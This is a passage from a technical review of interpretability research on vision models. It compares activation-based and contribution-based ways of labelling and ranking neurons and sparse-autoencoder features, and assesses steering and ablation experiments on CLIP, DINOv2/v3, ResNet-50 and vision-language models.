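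The two choices of image can differ even for a simple neuron. Suppose the next neuron computes max(0, A − B). On one photograph A is 10 and B is 12, so the output is 0. On another, A is 4 and B is 0, so the output is 4. The first photograph activates A more, but A contributes to the output only on the second.

Achtibat and colleagues found a similar difference in a VGG-16 network that classified a picture of a safe partly by a watermark. For the channels involved, the top-activating images suggested "white strokes", while the images where the channels were most relevant suggested "written characters". One of these channels, number 361, also helped the network recognise mops, whistles and can openers, many of whose pictures had similar watermarks. It was also relevant to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it might damage legitimate uses. When the researchers removed the 20 channels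 most relevant to the watermark, the network still recognised the safe, though less confidently.

Channels with the same label can also push the output in opposite directions. Four channels in another layer all fired on buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", while a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs of the channels' relevance for "laptop" were nearly reversed. The label "buttons" would fit all four channels but would not predict which answer each one supports.

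In one channel of a ResNet, average activation and average relevance correlated at 0.111 across positions. At a single, strongly active position, activation and relevance correlated at 0.547 across images. This agrees with the theory that activation is a better guide to which images a unit matters for than to which units matter, although one channel is a small sample.

### CODEC

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for groups of channels that contribute together. Their method, CODEC, first calculates how much each channel of a ResNet-50 contributes to the top logit, the score of the class the network predicts. They used integrated gradients with ten steps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and added up each channel's contributions over its positions. The calculation took about four hours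 on one GPU for all 16 blocks, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

To measure how concentrated the contributions are, they used the Hoyer index. For a list of n numbers, it is:

Hoyer index = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

L1 is the sum of the absolute values and L2 is the length of the list as a vector. The index is 1 if only one channel has a nonzero value and 0 if all channels have values of equal size. In every block, contributions were more concentrated than activations, and they became more concentrated with depth. This is partly expected, because each set of contributions concerns one predicted class, while the activations are used to predict all 1,000.

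A channel's contribution can be negative even though its activation after a ReLU can't be. In early blocks, channels with large positive contributions at some positions also tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened with depth, so later channels were more likely to either mainly raise or mainly lower the score on a given image.

Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions. Each input was the list of channel contributions for one image, and the dictionary had three times as many entries as the layer had channels. Each entry, which they call a mode, is a weighted group of channels that tend to contribute together. They kept only the positive contributions, so the modes don't reflect how channels count against a class. For comparison, they trained the same kind of autoencoder on the channels' activations. The two autoencoders explained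 85 and 84 per cent of the variance in their inputs on average.

For each ImageNet class, the researchers found the mode that correlated best with it and tested the mode's highest-weighted channels by removing them (ablation) and by removing all the others (preservation). Channels from contribution modes were more effective in both tests, and removing fewer of them was enough to stop the network from recognising the class. Their advantage in ablation grew sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks.

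The main example is the spider class "black widow". Removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two modes that correlated best with the class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes mostly unaffected. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. The method also worked for a broader category. Removing the channels of all dog-related modes from late blocks stopped the network from recognising dogs.

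These tests show that contributions can identify channels that matter to a class, but the design favours contributions over activations. A contribution to the top logit depends on which class the network predicted, and that class is usually the correct one. Even without labels, the contribution autoencoder therefore received a lot of class information that the activation autoencoder did not, and the tests then measured accuracy by class. The researchers also drew their test images from the validation set they had used to find the modes.

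They also did not test a simple ranking by activation. They compared two decompositions, so the activation modes may have performed worse partly because an autoencoder grouped the channels badly for this purpose. A fairer test of activation size would remove the channels that are most active on black widows, relative to their average on other images, and compare the effect with that of removing an equal number chosen by contribution.

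The effects were weaker in ViT-B, a vision transformer. Melander and colleagues summed contributions over tokens, as they had over positions in ResNet-50, and note that this may suit transformers less well. They tested the token vectors, the hidden neurons of the small networks and the attention outputs separately. Removing a whole small network or attention layer from one block lowers accuracy by only about 10 per cent, because the token vectors carry information past it. Contribution modes still did better than activation modes for all three, although the advantage disappeared in the last layers for the small networks.

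The results for token vectors are the most useful evidence about labels. In the deeper half of the model, removing an activation mode's channels harmed other classes more than the class the mode correlated with. Yet activation modes correlated with classes more strongly than contribution modes did. A label based on that correlation would have been a poor guide to the effect of removing the channels. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels may represent a class while suppressing it.

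### Which patches make a feature fire

Gradients can also run from a feature back to the image to show what makes the feature fire. *SALVE* (2025) does this by adapting a common heatmap method, replacing the class score with a feature's activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes CaFE, a similar method for CLIP's image encoder. CaFE starts from a token where a feature is active and traces the activation back through the autoencoder and the transformer. It scores each image patch by how much it contributed, and the map of these scores is the feature's effective receptive field.

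This map of causes can differ from the map of where the feature is active, because attention moves information between patches. A feature the researchers called "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, while the map of causes highlighted spilled pills elsewhere. The feature fired only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. Another feature looked like a detector for open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. A labeller given only the most active patches would probably have mislabelled both features.

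To test the maps, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original, highest-scoring first. The feature's activation recovered faster in this order than when they added the most active patches first. The gain was large overall but modest for features that are active where their concept appears. A version of relevance propagation adapted to attention identified the causes of the activation better than integrated gradients or plain gradients did.

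They also checked 100 features in each layer by hand for ones whose most active patches were in the wrong place. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent. These judgements are subjective, but they suggest that activation maps are adequate for most features and unreliable for a noticeable minority in late layers.

Like the earlier tests that edited images, this one doesn't measure how the feature affects CLIP's output. A few patches on a blank background are also unlike the photographs CLIP normally receives, so a feature might respond to them differently.

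### Reading importance from activation frequency

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and measured gradients. Features that were active more often also had higher average activations, a correlation the researchers described as "indicating their greater importance".

The correlation can't show that, because neither quantity involves the model's output. It may also be partly automatic. If the average includes tokens where the feature is inactive, it equals the frequency multiplied by the average when active. A feature with an activation of 2 on half of all tokens averages 1, while one with an activation of 10 on 1 per cent of tokens averages 0.1. If the average covers only active tokens, TopK can still make the two quantities correlate, since features with larger activations are more often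 among the top k.

The paper's interventions test features that the researchers chose by gradient. For each image, they built a circuit, a small set of features in each layer linked by estimated effects on the predicted class. They measured faithfulness, the share of the class's score that remains when the model keeps only the circuit. The table shows average faithfulness, in per cent, over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 images.

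| Features in the circuit | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Chosen with ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Chosen with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The correction reduces noise that attention and normalisation add to the gradients. Its effect is large, so this noise may distort the results of any study that uses plain gradients in vision transformers, including comparisons in which activation seems to do nearly as well as gradients.

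In another intervention, the researchers looked for spurious features in the supervised transformer. Its circuit for "freight car" included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. They removed one such feature for each of seven classes. A score for distinguishing real members of the class from images with only the spurious feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. The researchers found these features through circuits and chose them by hand, so this result doesn't support ranking features by frequency or average activation either.

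Randomly chosen features are a weak control here, as they were in Sharma's experiment. To test the claim about importance, the researchers could build circuits of the same size from the features with the highest average activations and compare their faithfulness with that of the circuits chosen by gradient.

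## Labels found by changing a unit and observing the result

Labels based on activating images describe what makes a unit fire. To describe the unit's effect on the output, a researcher can change its activation and name what changes. Encoders such as CLIP output only a list of numbers, so a second network must first turn the numbers into an image or a sentence.

### Drawing a feature's effect

In 2024, Gytis Daujotas steered a sparse autoencoder feature from a CLIP image encoder and had a diffusion model draw a picture from the altered output, as *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) describes. Applying each feature to the same starting picture gives a preview of its effect, which a researcher can compare with the feature's top-activating images. Suppose those images show pies on checked tablecloths. If turning the feature up adds checks to a picture of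 a bicycle, "checked pattern" is a better label than "pie".

An image generator needs no extra decoder because its output is already a picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this to measure how much individual units control the objects in generated scenes.

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether labels based on activation also describe features' effects in the image generator SDXL Turbo. GPT-4o labelled the features of one block using images that activate them. The researchers then gave the generator an empty prompt and turned on one feature at a time. The CLIP similarity between the resulting picture and the feature's label averaged 0.19, compared with 0.21 for images that strongly activate the feature and 0.12 for random images. In this block, the labels therefore described the features' effects almost as well as they described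 the images that activate them.

The result may not hold for features with subtler effects. Surkov and colleagues labelled only this block, because GPT-4o's labels for the others were unsatisfactory. In a second block, they saw no connection between the previews and the top-activating images. In a third, the previews looked like plain textures.

Takatsuki and colleagues checked whether such pictures predict what happens when an attention head is removed from a CLIP encoder. For each head, they fed the encoder random noise and pushed the head's output far towards its value on a real photograph. They kept all later components at their values for noise, so the decoded picture showed only the head's direct contribution. They then pasted a flower onto photographs and had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose pictures showed a flower. Removing those heads moved the encoder's output back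 towards the photograph without the flower. Choosing heads this way worked nearly as well as choosing them by their measured effect, and better than choosing them at random.

### Asking a language model what it sees

A vision-language model already contains a network that turns the encoder's output into words. The method in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* uses that network to write labels:

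1. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on one layer of the vision encoder.
2. They give the encoder a plain white image.
3. They add one feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a constant, to every token in that layer.
4. They ask the language model to describe the "highlighted element" in one sentence.

This method takes one run of the model per feature and needs no probing dataset. For comparison, the same language model wrote labels from each feature's five top-activating images, with either the inactive patches covered or a heatmap over the active ones. A combined method showed the language model those five images while steering the feature in each.

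The table gives average scores for a middle layer of the encoder in Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. IoU is the overlap score Zhang and colleagues used, and AUC is the measure used in the LINE comparison.

| Label based on | IoU | AUC | Activation on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Top images, inactive patches covered | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 |
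| Top images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Both, inactive patches covered | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 |
| Both, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 |

Steering alone had the lowest AUC, but adding it to the top images improved every score. The labels depend on the feature. When the researchers added random directions of the same length instead, the AUC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than chance, and the activation on generated pictures fell almost to zero.

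Larger language models wrote better steering labels, with gains at each step from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Steering also did better in a later layer of the encoder, where its AUC of 0.773 was close to the 0.782 for top images with covered patches, but the combined method with heatmaps reached 0.908.

All these scores test whether a label describes what activates the feature. If a feature's effect differs from what activates it, a correct description of the effect will score badly. The comparison therefore can't show whether steering labels describe effects better, which is the main reason to want them.

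Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how well labels describe both what activates a language model feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the output test, a judge reads a label and three sets of texts and has to pick the set the model wrote with the labelled feature turned up. For one group of Gemma 2 features, labels based on activating texts passed 49.2 per cent of the time and labels based on the words a feature promotes passed 56.5 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Labels based on activating texts were better at describing what activates a feature, and combined labels generally did best on both tests.

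One feature fires on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Both descriptions are needed to explain why it promotes phrases like "bidding war". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that, in language models, steering features that respond strongly to a concept rarely makes the model produce it.

### Backgrounds labelled as animals

Steering a feature on a white image helps to avoid mistakes like labelling a leaf feature "frogs", because the image contains no animals. For one feature, the label from top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the steering label described thin branches with small, dark berries.

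The researchers examined the 300 features for which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. When the language model saw heatmaps, it named an animal for 125 features that steering had labelled as background. When it saw images with the inactive patches covered, it did so for only 23, so most of these errors came from leaving the animal visible. Steering the feature while showing the heatmaps only reduced the number to 116, so the white image seems to matter more than the steering here. The error is probably less common in the whole dictionary, because these features were chosen for their large differences in score.

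A researcher can check the label from top images and the label from steering against each other. Top-image labels that were closer in meaning to the steering label scored better on generated pictures. However, the same language model wrote both labels, so some of the agreement could come from the way it tends to describe things.

Steering labels also named low-level properties more often. The researchers searched these labels and found features for depth and perspective in Gemma 3's encoder. An earlier study had considered such features unique to DINOv2.

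### RecSAEI

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edit real photographs instead of a blank image. Their method, RecSAEI, is meant to separate properties that occur in the same patches, such as the colour and the shape of a bird's tail. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the patch tokens that enter the last block of two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. To preview one feature on one photograph, the program takes these steps:

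1. It records the feature's activation z at each of the 256 patches.
2. It selects the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80 per cent of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches.
3. It changes each selected token h along the feature's decoder direction w, using the formula below.
4. It runs the last block and passes the resulting patch tokens to RAEv2, a decoder trained to turn the encoder's patch tokens back into an image.

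h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

γ sets the strength of the edit. If a feature's activation at a patch is 5, γ = 0 subtracts 5w and removes the feature, γ = 1 changes nothing, and γ = 4 adds 15w. The program edits the original token, so the edit doesn't introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The researcher compares a version with the feature reduced to a version with it increased.

In one example, a feature's top-activating images show birds with pale tail feathers. The images also share other properties, so the feature might instead respond to the tail's pose, its prominence, or birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature's activation, the tail became whiter, which supports a label like "bright white tail feathers" over the alternatives.

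### From the class token back to the patches

The class token is often closer to the model's output than the patch tokens, but RAEv2 generates the image only from patch tokens, so editing a feature of the final class token would leave the image unchanged. Gu and colleagues therefore look for patch features that influence the class token feature, and steer those patch features together.

They start from the class token feature's activation and calculate its gradient g with respect to each patch token before the last block. They keep the patches with the largest gradients, again up to 80 per cent of the total. Each patch feature then gets a score:

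score = Σ |z (g · w)|

The sum runs over the selected patches. Each term is the previous section's estimate of contribution, activation times gradient, with its sign removed so that positive and negative values at different patches don't cancel. The program adds up the decoder directions of the highest-scoring patch features, weighting each by g · w. It then moves the selected patches along this combined direction, runs the last block and decodes.

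For one class token feature, the pictures gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

Steering along the gradient g itself is simpler, but it failed at moderate strengths. Gu and colleagues tested this on 128 class token features by decoding each edited image and running it through the encoder again. At one strength, steering raised the target feature by 342.5 inside the model, but in the decoded picture the feature was 18.5 lower than without steering, and the picture had collapsed into strong colour shifts. With 256 patch features, an edit of the same size raised the target by 99.8 inside the model and by 33.9 in the decoded picture.

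As in the tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues, activation is useful as one factor in an importance score but ranks features differently when used alone. When Gu and colleagues ranked patch features by gradient alone, 96 per cent of the top 128 were inactive in the selected patches, and steering them was less stable at higher strengths. For one class token feature, the patch feature with the third-highest score had an average activation of 59, while the one with the fifth-highest had 78. The top-scoring patch feature fires mainly on the background, and Gu and colleagues think it helps indicate that an object is present elsewhere in the image.

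### Do the reconstructions help to predict activation?

Gu and colleagues tested the previews with pairs of new photographs. The encoder represents the two photographs in each pair similarly, but one activates the feature far more than the other. A judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, was given some evidence about the feature and had to choose the photograph with the higher activation. Each test used five pairs for each of 1,000 features, and random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. NABirds contains photographs of bird species, and Cars contains photographs of car models.

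| Evidence shown to the judge | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | Cars, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label from top images | 62.8 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
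| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 69.2 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Low-activation images helped much more than reconstructions did. On NABirds with DINOv3, they raised accuracy from 66.3 to 73.0 per cent, and adding reconstructions then raised it to 74.8. Adding reconstructions to the other images helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where reconstructions lowered accuracy from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent, and by 3.3 points when low-activation images were not used. ImageNet's classes differ in more obvious ways than bird species do, so ordinary photographs may already separate most of the possible meanings.

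Most of the gain disappeared when the judge saw only a written label. In a smaller test on 200 NABirds features, the judge's accuracy was 67.3 per cent with labels written from top- and low-activation images, and 67.1 per cent with labels written from those images and the reconstructions. When the judge saw the images instead of a label, adding the reconstructions raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.9 per cent. Gu and colleagues suggest that one short sentence can't hold all the information in the pictures. So far, decoding has improved written labels only when there were no low-activation images to compare.

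Like the scores for the steering labels, this test covers only what activates the feature, and not the feature's effect on a classifier.

### Edits outside the normal range

A steered activation, like a register set to zero, may be unlike any that real images produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc, although each number is within its normal range.

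Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it does not affect the later layers and "pernicious" if it causes computations that normal inputs never trigger. In the second case, the preview could show a clear and repeatable effect that has no role in the model's ordinary behaviour. This is a particular risk with the white image in the Gemma 3 experiments, because the program adds the same direction to all 4,096 of its tokens. RecSAEI edits only patches where the feature is already active, but γ = 4 still quadruples the activation.

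Checking that the altered activation stays close to normal ones may not be enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts, so they knew which interventions depended on them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, distance to the nearest normal activation poorly predicted which had used a planted pathway. Its AUC never exceeded 0.62 and was below chance on one of the two tasks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, their detector flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions, compared with about 30 per cent in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The problem may therefore be rare for some models and methods and common for others.

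The label can also depend on how strongly a researcher changes the unit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a language model feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated it. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a moderate positive strength, the model sometimes wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and at a higher strength the disclaimers disappeared.

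### What the second network adds

The picture or sentence also reflects the associations of the network that produces it. Given the white image with no feature steered, the versions of Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters correctly described a blank space, but the 27-billion version, which writes the best steering labels, described a "bird in flight". A steering label that mentions a bird therefore needs to be compared with what the model writes without steering.

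In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when one language model describes another's activations. Llama 3 answered questions about people, countries and products as accurately from the original text alone as the better of two methods did from the activations. Both averaged 0.64. When the two models had learned different facts, the descriptions often reflected the facts learned by the describing model. A white image gives a language model much less to guess from, and the failure of random directions shows that steering labels contain information about the feature. But the language model can still add details that don't come from the feature.

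Image decoders can add details too, and Takatsuki and colleagues warn that a diffusion decoder may introduce artefacts. If white tails usually occur with a certain wing pattern in a decoder's training images, the decoder might draw that pattern whenever the tail turns white. Gemma 3's language model normally processes the encoder's output, whereas RAEv2 plays no part in a classifier built on DINOv3. RAEv2's picture therefore shows how an edit changes the decoder's output, and the classifier may respond to something else.

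Gu and colleagues checked their pictures by running them through the encoder again. If a picture correctly shows a feature increasing, the feature's activation on that picture should also increase. For single patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. For class token features steered through groups of patch features, the figure was 87.0 per cent. A failure could come from the feature, the last block or the decoder, and the test doesn't show which. Researchers can still use the test as a filter, basing labels only on pictures that move the feature in the intended direction.

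## Using labelled features to explain and steer models

In August 2024, Gytis Daujotas made the clearest statement in favour of activation size, calling activation mass "a reasonable proxy for importance". He had trained a sparse autoencoder on the output vectors of a CLIP image encoder, which some diffusion models use to guide image generation. When he lowered the activation of features for fog, the fog in the picture became fainter, and when he lowered features for an animal, the animal shrank until it disappeared.

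### Grouping features by activation mass

Daujotas needed a measure of importance because his autoencoder had too many features to adjust by hand. About 60 of its 81,920 features were active on an average image, and several of those might describe the same cat. He therefore combined them into groups that a user can turn up or down together:

1. The program encodes an image and takes the decoder direction of each active feature, scaled to length one.
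2. It sorts these directions into k clusters with spherical k-means, which puts directions with small angles between them together. Features with larger activations have more influence on where the clusters form.
3. It repeats this for a range of values of k.
4. It keeps the largest k for which every cluster has an activation mass of at least τ.

He found thresholds (τ) of 5 and 20 most useful. Suppose the program splits an image's features into three clusters with masses of 45, 30 and 15. That division passes if τ is 5 but fails if τ is 20, while two clusters of 45 would pass at both thresholds. The threshold is meant to prevent groups that make no visible difference to the picture.

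Daujotas's evidence is qualitative, and his examples mostly vary one kind of feature at a time. They show that a feature has more effect when its activation is larger, as the formula of activation times alignment also predicts. The grouping also needs evidence that masses can be compared between groups, and for this he offers only the observation that weakly active features tend to be less noticeable. One could test this directly by removing each group in turn and checking whether the picture changes most when the groups with the most mass are removed.

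Activation mass is probably a better proxy for a feature's importance in a generator than in a classifier. A linear class score depends on the image vector along only one direction, so a strongly active feature can have no effect on it. A generator uses the whole vector, so a large change in almost any direction is likely to alter the picture. The amount the picture changes also has no sign, whereas a feature can raise or lower a class score.

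Clustering similar features also makes a group's mass, the sum of its activations, a better measure of the size of its contribution. If decoder directions have length one, two features with activations of 10 add a vector of length 20 when they point the same way, but only about 14 when they are perpendicular. The mass is 20 in both cases. Even when the mass matches the vector's length, a generator may respond more to some directions than to others.

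A feature's effect also depends on what else is active. For his previews, Daujotas set the chosen features to a fixed value, usually between 20 and 150. He also reduced the activations of the neutral starting picture to a fifth of their original values, because the picture was otherwise harder to override.

### Fitting a label and steering the output

In the experiment on 65,536 CLIP features from the first section, Kulkarni and colleagues compared how well each feature fits its label with how well it steers a model. They measured label fit using CLIP-Dissect's score for the feature's best match among the concepts in Broden.

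The steering score measures how closely LLaVA's one-word description of a white image matches a feature's label when that feature is turned up. LLaVA is a vision-language model built on the encoder. Turning up a feature labelled "bread" made it answer "bread", while turning up one labelled "chocolate syrup" made it answer "cookie".

They counted a score as high if it was above the average for all features. The table shows the percentage of features in each group for the original setup and three variations. In the second column, they used a lower cutoff for steering, the average score of the encoder's own neurons. The third column is for a version of LLaVA with DINOv2 as its encoder, and the last is for UnCLIP, an image generator.

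| Features with high scores for | CLIP and LLaVA | Same, lower steering cut | DINOv2 and LLaVA | CLIP and UnCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and steering | 18.84 | 29.14 | 19.82 | 11.88 |
| Label only | 19.87 | 9.58 | 23.35 | 14.53 |
| Steering only | 25.03 | 43.42 | 23.75 | 42.76 |
| Neither | 36.26 | 17.86 | 33.07 | 30.84 |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most features are not useful for both explanation and control. But the share in the first row is small partly because scores are split into high and low at the average. In the first column, 38.7 per cent of features have a high label score and 43.9 per cent have a high steering score. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17 per cent of features would have both. The actual share is 18.84 per cent, which better supports the conclusion that the scores are nearly independent.

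The lower cut changes the shares a lot but not this conclusion. With it, 75 per cent of the well-labelled features steer well, compared with 71 per cent of the others. For UnCLIP, 45 per cent of the well-labelled features steer well, compared with 58 per cent of the others. The UnCLIP steering score compares the generated picture with the feature's top-activating images instead of its label, so the columns aren't fully comparable.

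The fixed concept list affects both scores. If the right word for a feature isn't in Broden, CLIP-Dissect assigns the nearest one, and the feature may get a low steering score even if it always produces the same sensible answer. CLIP-Dissect assigned 96.3 per cent of Broden's concepts to at least one feature, but only 28 per cent of a longer list, the 20,000 most common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that the autoencoder doesn't represent many concepts. But each feature gets only one label, so some of the missing words may have come second to a near-synonym.

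The blank image limits what steering can show. A feature that darkens shadows or changes the texture of fur has nothing to act on. A feature that works only in combination with others will also seem ineffective, and a one-word answer will not show any effect too small to change the word.

Steering also depends on the model that receives the features. Kulkarni and colleagues trained units to represent 1,329 concepts and compared the concepts' steering scores in LLaVA and UnCLIP. The correlation was only 0.06, so a good steering score in one model does not guarantee a good score in another. The two models use different CLIP encoders and layers, which may explain part of the difference.

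Kulkarni and colleagues also set each feature to zero and recorded how much the autoencoder's reconstruction error rose, which depends heavily on how often and how strongly the feature fires. The average rise was largest, at 16 millionths, for features that neither had a good label nor steered well. It was 11 millionths for those that only steered well, 3.9 for those that did well on both, and 1.4 for those with only a good label. The researchers describe the first group as largely inactive, so a few very active features may account for most of its average.

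### Replacing the features that score badly

Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy is to delete the features with the lowest combined scores and add new units for concepts that the rest don't cover. They kept 30,000 features and added about 2,200 concept units, each with its own direction for changing the activations. They trained the new units with three aims:

- Together with the retained features, the units should reconstruct the encoder's activations.
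- Each unit's activation should match CLIP's score for its concept on the same image.
- When the program encodes the reconstructed activations again, it should recover the same concept scores, so that changing a unit really changes its concept.

The average label score for LLaVA rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and the steering score on white images rose from 0.203 to 0.250. The table shows where these gains came from.

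| Units | Label score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Retained features and new units | 0.244 | 0.250 |

The whole gain in steering came from deleting features that steered badly. The new units had better labels than the retained features but steered less well, so adding them slightly lowered the average. Selecting features by a score will almost always raise their average on that score. More usefully, the smaller dictionary lost little information, since CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet with the reconstructed activations fell only from 74.07 to 73.78 per cent.

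Across UnCLIP and the two versions of LLaVA, Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1 per cent in interpretability and 14.5 per cent in steering. The interpretability figure averages two measures. The label score rose by 50 to 59 per cent, while a score for how well each feature keeps to a single concept rose by only 8 to 10 per cent. The steering figure seems too high, because they give a gain of 14 per cent for the LLaVA version with DINOv2, although its two steering scores rose by only about 7 per cent each. Correcting this lowers the overall average to about 12 per cent. The steering gain for UnCLIP was only 2 per cent.

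### How many CLIP features steer at all

A feature can also steer a model reliably towards something other than its label. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used a measure that ignores labels. They had CLIP assign probabilities to 5,000 words for each image, set one feature to a high value on all patches, and recorded the new probabilities. The steerability of the feature is:

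S = Σ (p′ − p)²

Here p and p′ are a word's probability before and after steering. The sum is over all words, and the researchers average the changes over images. S is about 1 if steering moves all the probability onto one word that had almost none before, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n such words.

The researchers counted a feature as steerable if S was above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11 per cent) passed. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". A feature can also pass by promoting a few unrelated words, so a high score doesn't show that it has a clear meaning. A feature with a clear meaning may score low because the vocabulary has no word for it, which the researchers suspect happened with one that promoted "sand", "desert",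 "beach" and "ground".

Steering a quarter of the layer's neurons reached about 50 words, while steering a quarter of the autoencoder's features reached about 550. But the first group had only 192 neurons, and the second had roughly 12,000 features. Neurons reached more words per unit, so the autoencoder's advantage here comes from having many more features.

These results show what features do when steered to an activation of 150, a value chosen because higher ones had no further effect. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that this steering may push the model outside its normal range. The share of features that matter at their usual activations could be quite different.

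### Suppressing hair colour, backgrounds and written words

Joseph and colleagues also used features to remove misleading information. In one task, CLIP had to classify the gender of people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is a misleading clue. The researchers zeroed features whose average activation was higher on blond people than on others by at least a set threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on validation images.

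Accuracy on the group that CLIP classified worst rose from 77.78 to 81.11 per cent, and overall accuracy also rose slightly. The same procedure with neurons reached 78.89 per cent at best. The published percentages fit a group of 180 test images, which would mean that only six more images were classified correctly. The gain is also less impressive because it is the best result from several layers and autoencoders. In a second task, with birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose only from 22.43 to 24.61 per cent.

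The defence against misleading text had a larger effect. CLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on it. The researchers added misleading text to ImageNet photographs and selected features whose average activation was at least 1 higher with the text than without it. They also selected features with similar decoder directions, then set all 495 selected features, out of 49,152 in the last layer, to zero.

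The table compares accuracy on three collections of images with misleading text. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that learns an extra token to put before each class name.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing the features alone beat Defense-Prefix on only one of the three collections, although the abstract presents the defence as better than the state of the art. Combining the two methods matched or beat Defense-Prefix on all three, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points.

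The evidence that these features matter comes from removing them, as it did when Hernandez and colleagues deleted text-sensitive neurons. Activation was still useful for finding the features. The researchers compared each feature's activation on the same photographs with and without text, which excluded features that activate strongly on every image. Ranking by activation mass would have kept those features.

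### From a highlighted patch to a changed prediction

Stevens and colleagues similarly use activation size to find candidate features, which they then test by intervention. When a user highlighted the wing of a blue jay, their program suggested a feature for blue feathers because it activated strongly there. Suppressing that feature changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers.

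Stevens and colleagues also tested a model that uses patch activations from DINOv2 to assign a class to every part of a scene. Suppressing a feature for sand on all patches changed the former sand areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. They take this as evidence that features are largely independent. But little change elsewhere is to be expected, because the sand feature is probably inactive on most patches without sand, and only one transformer layer follows the edit, which leaves little opportunity for its effects to spread to other patches.

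These examples support the labels better than top-activating images alone, because the change in the output fits the label. But they are individual examples found through an interactive tool, and they don't show how often the most active feature in a patch has such an effect. Suppressing another feature with a similar activation on the same wing would help show whether the effect was specific to "blue feathers". A larger test could suppress the ten most active features one at a time on each of many photographs and record how often the most active one has the largest effect.

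### Amplifying every active feature

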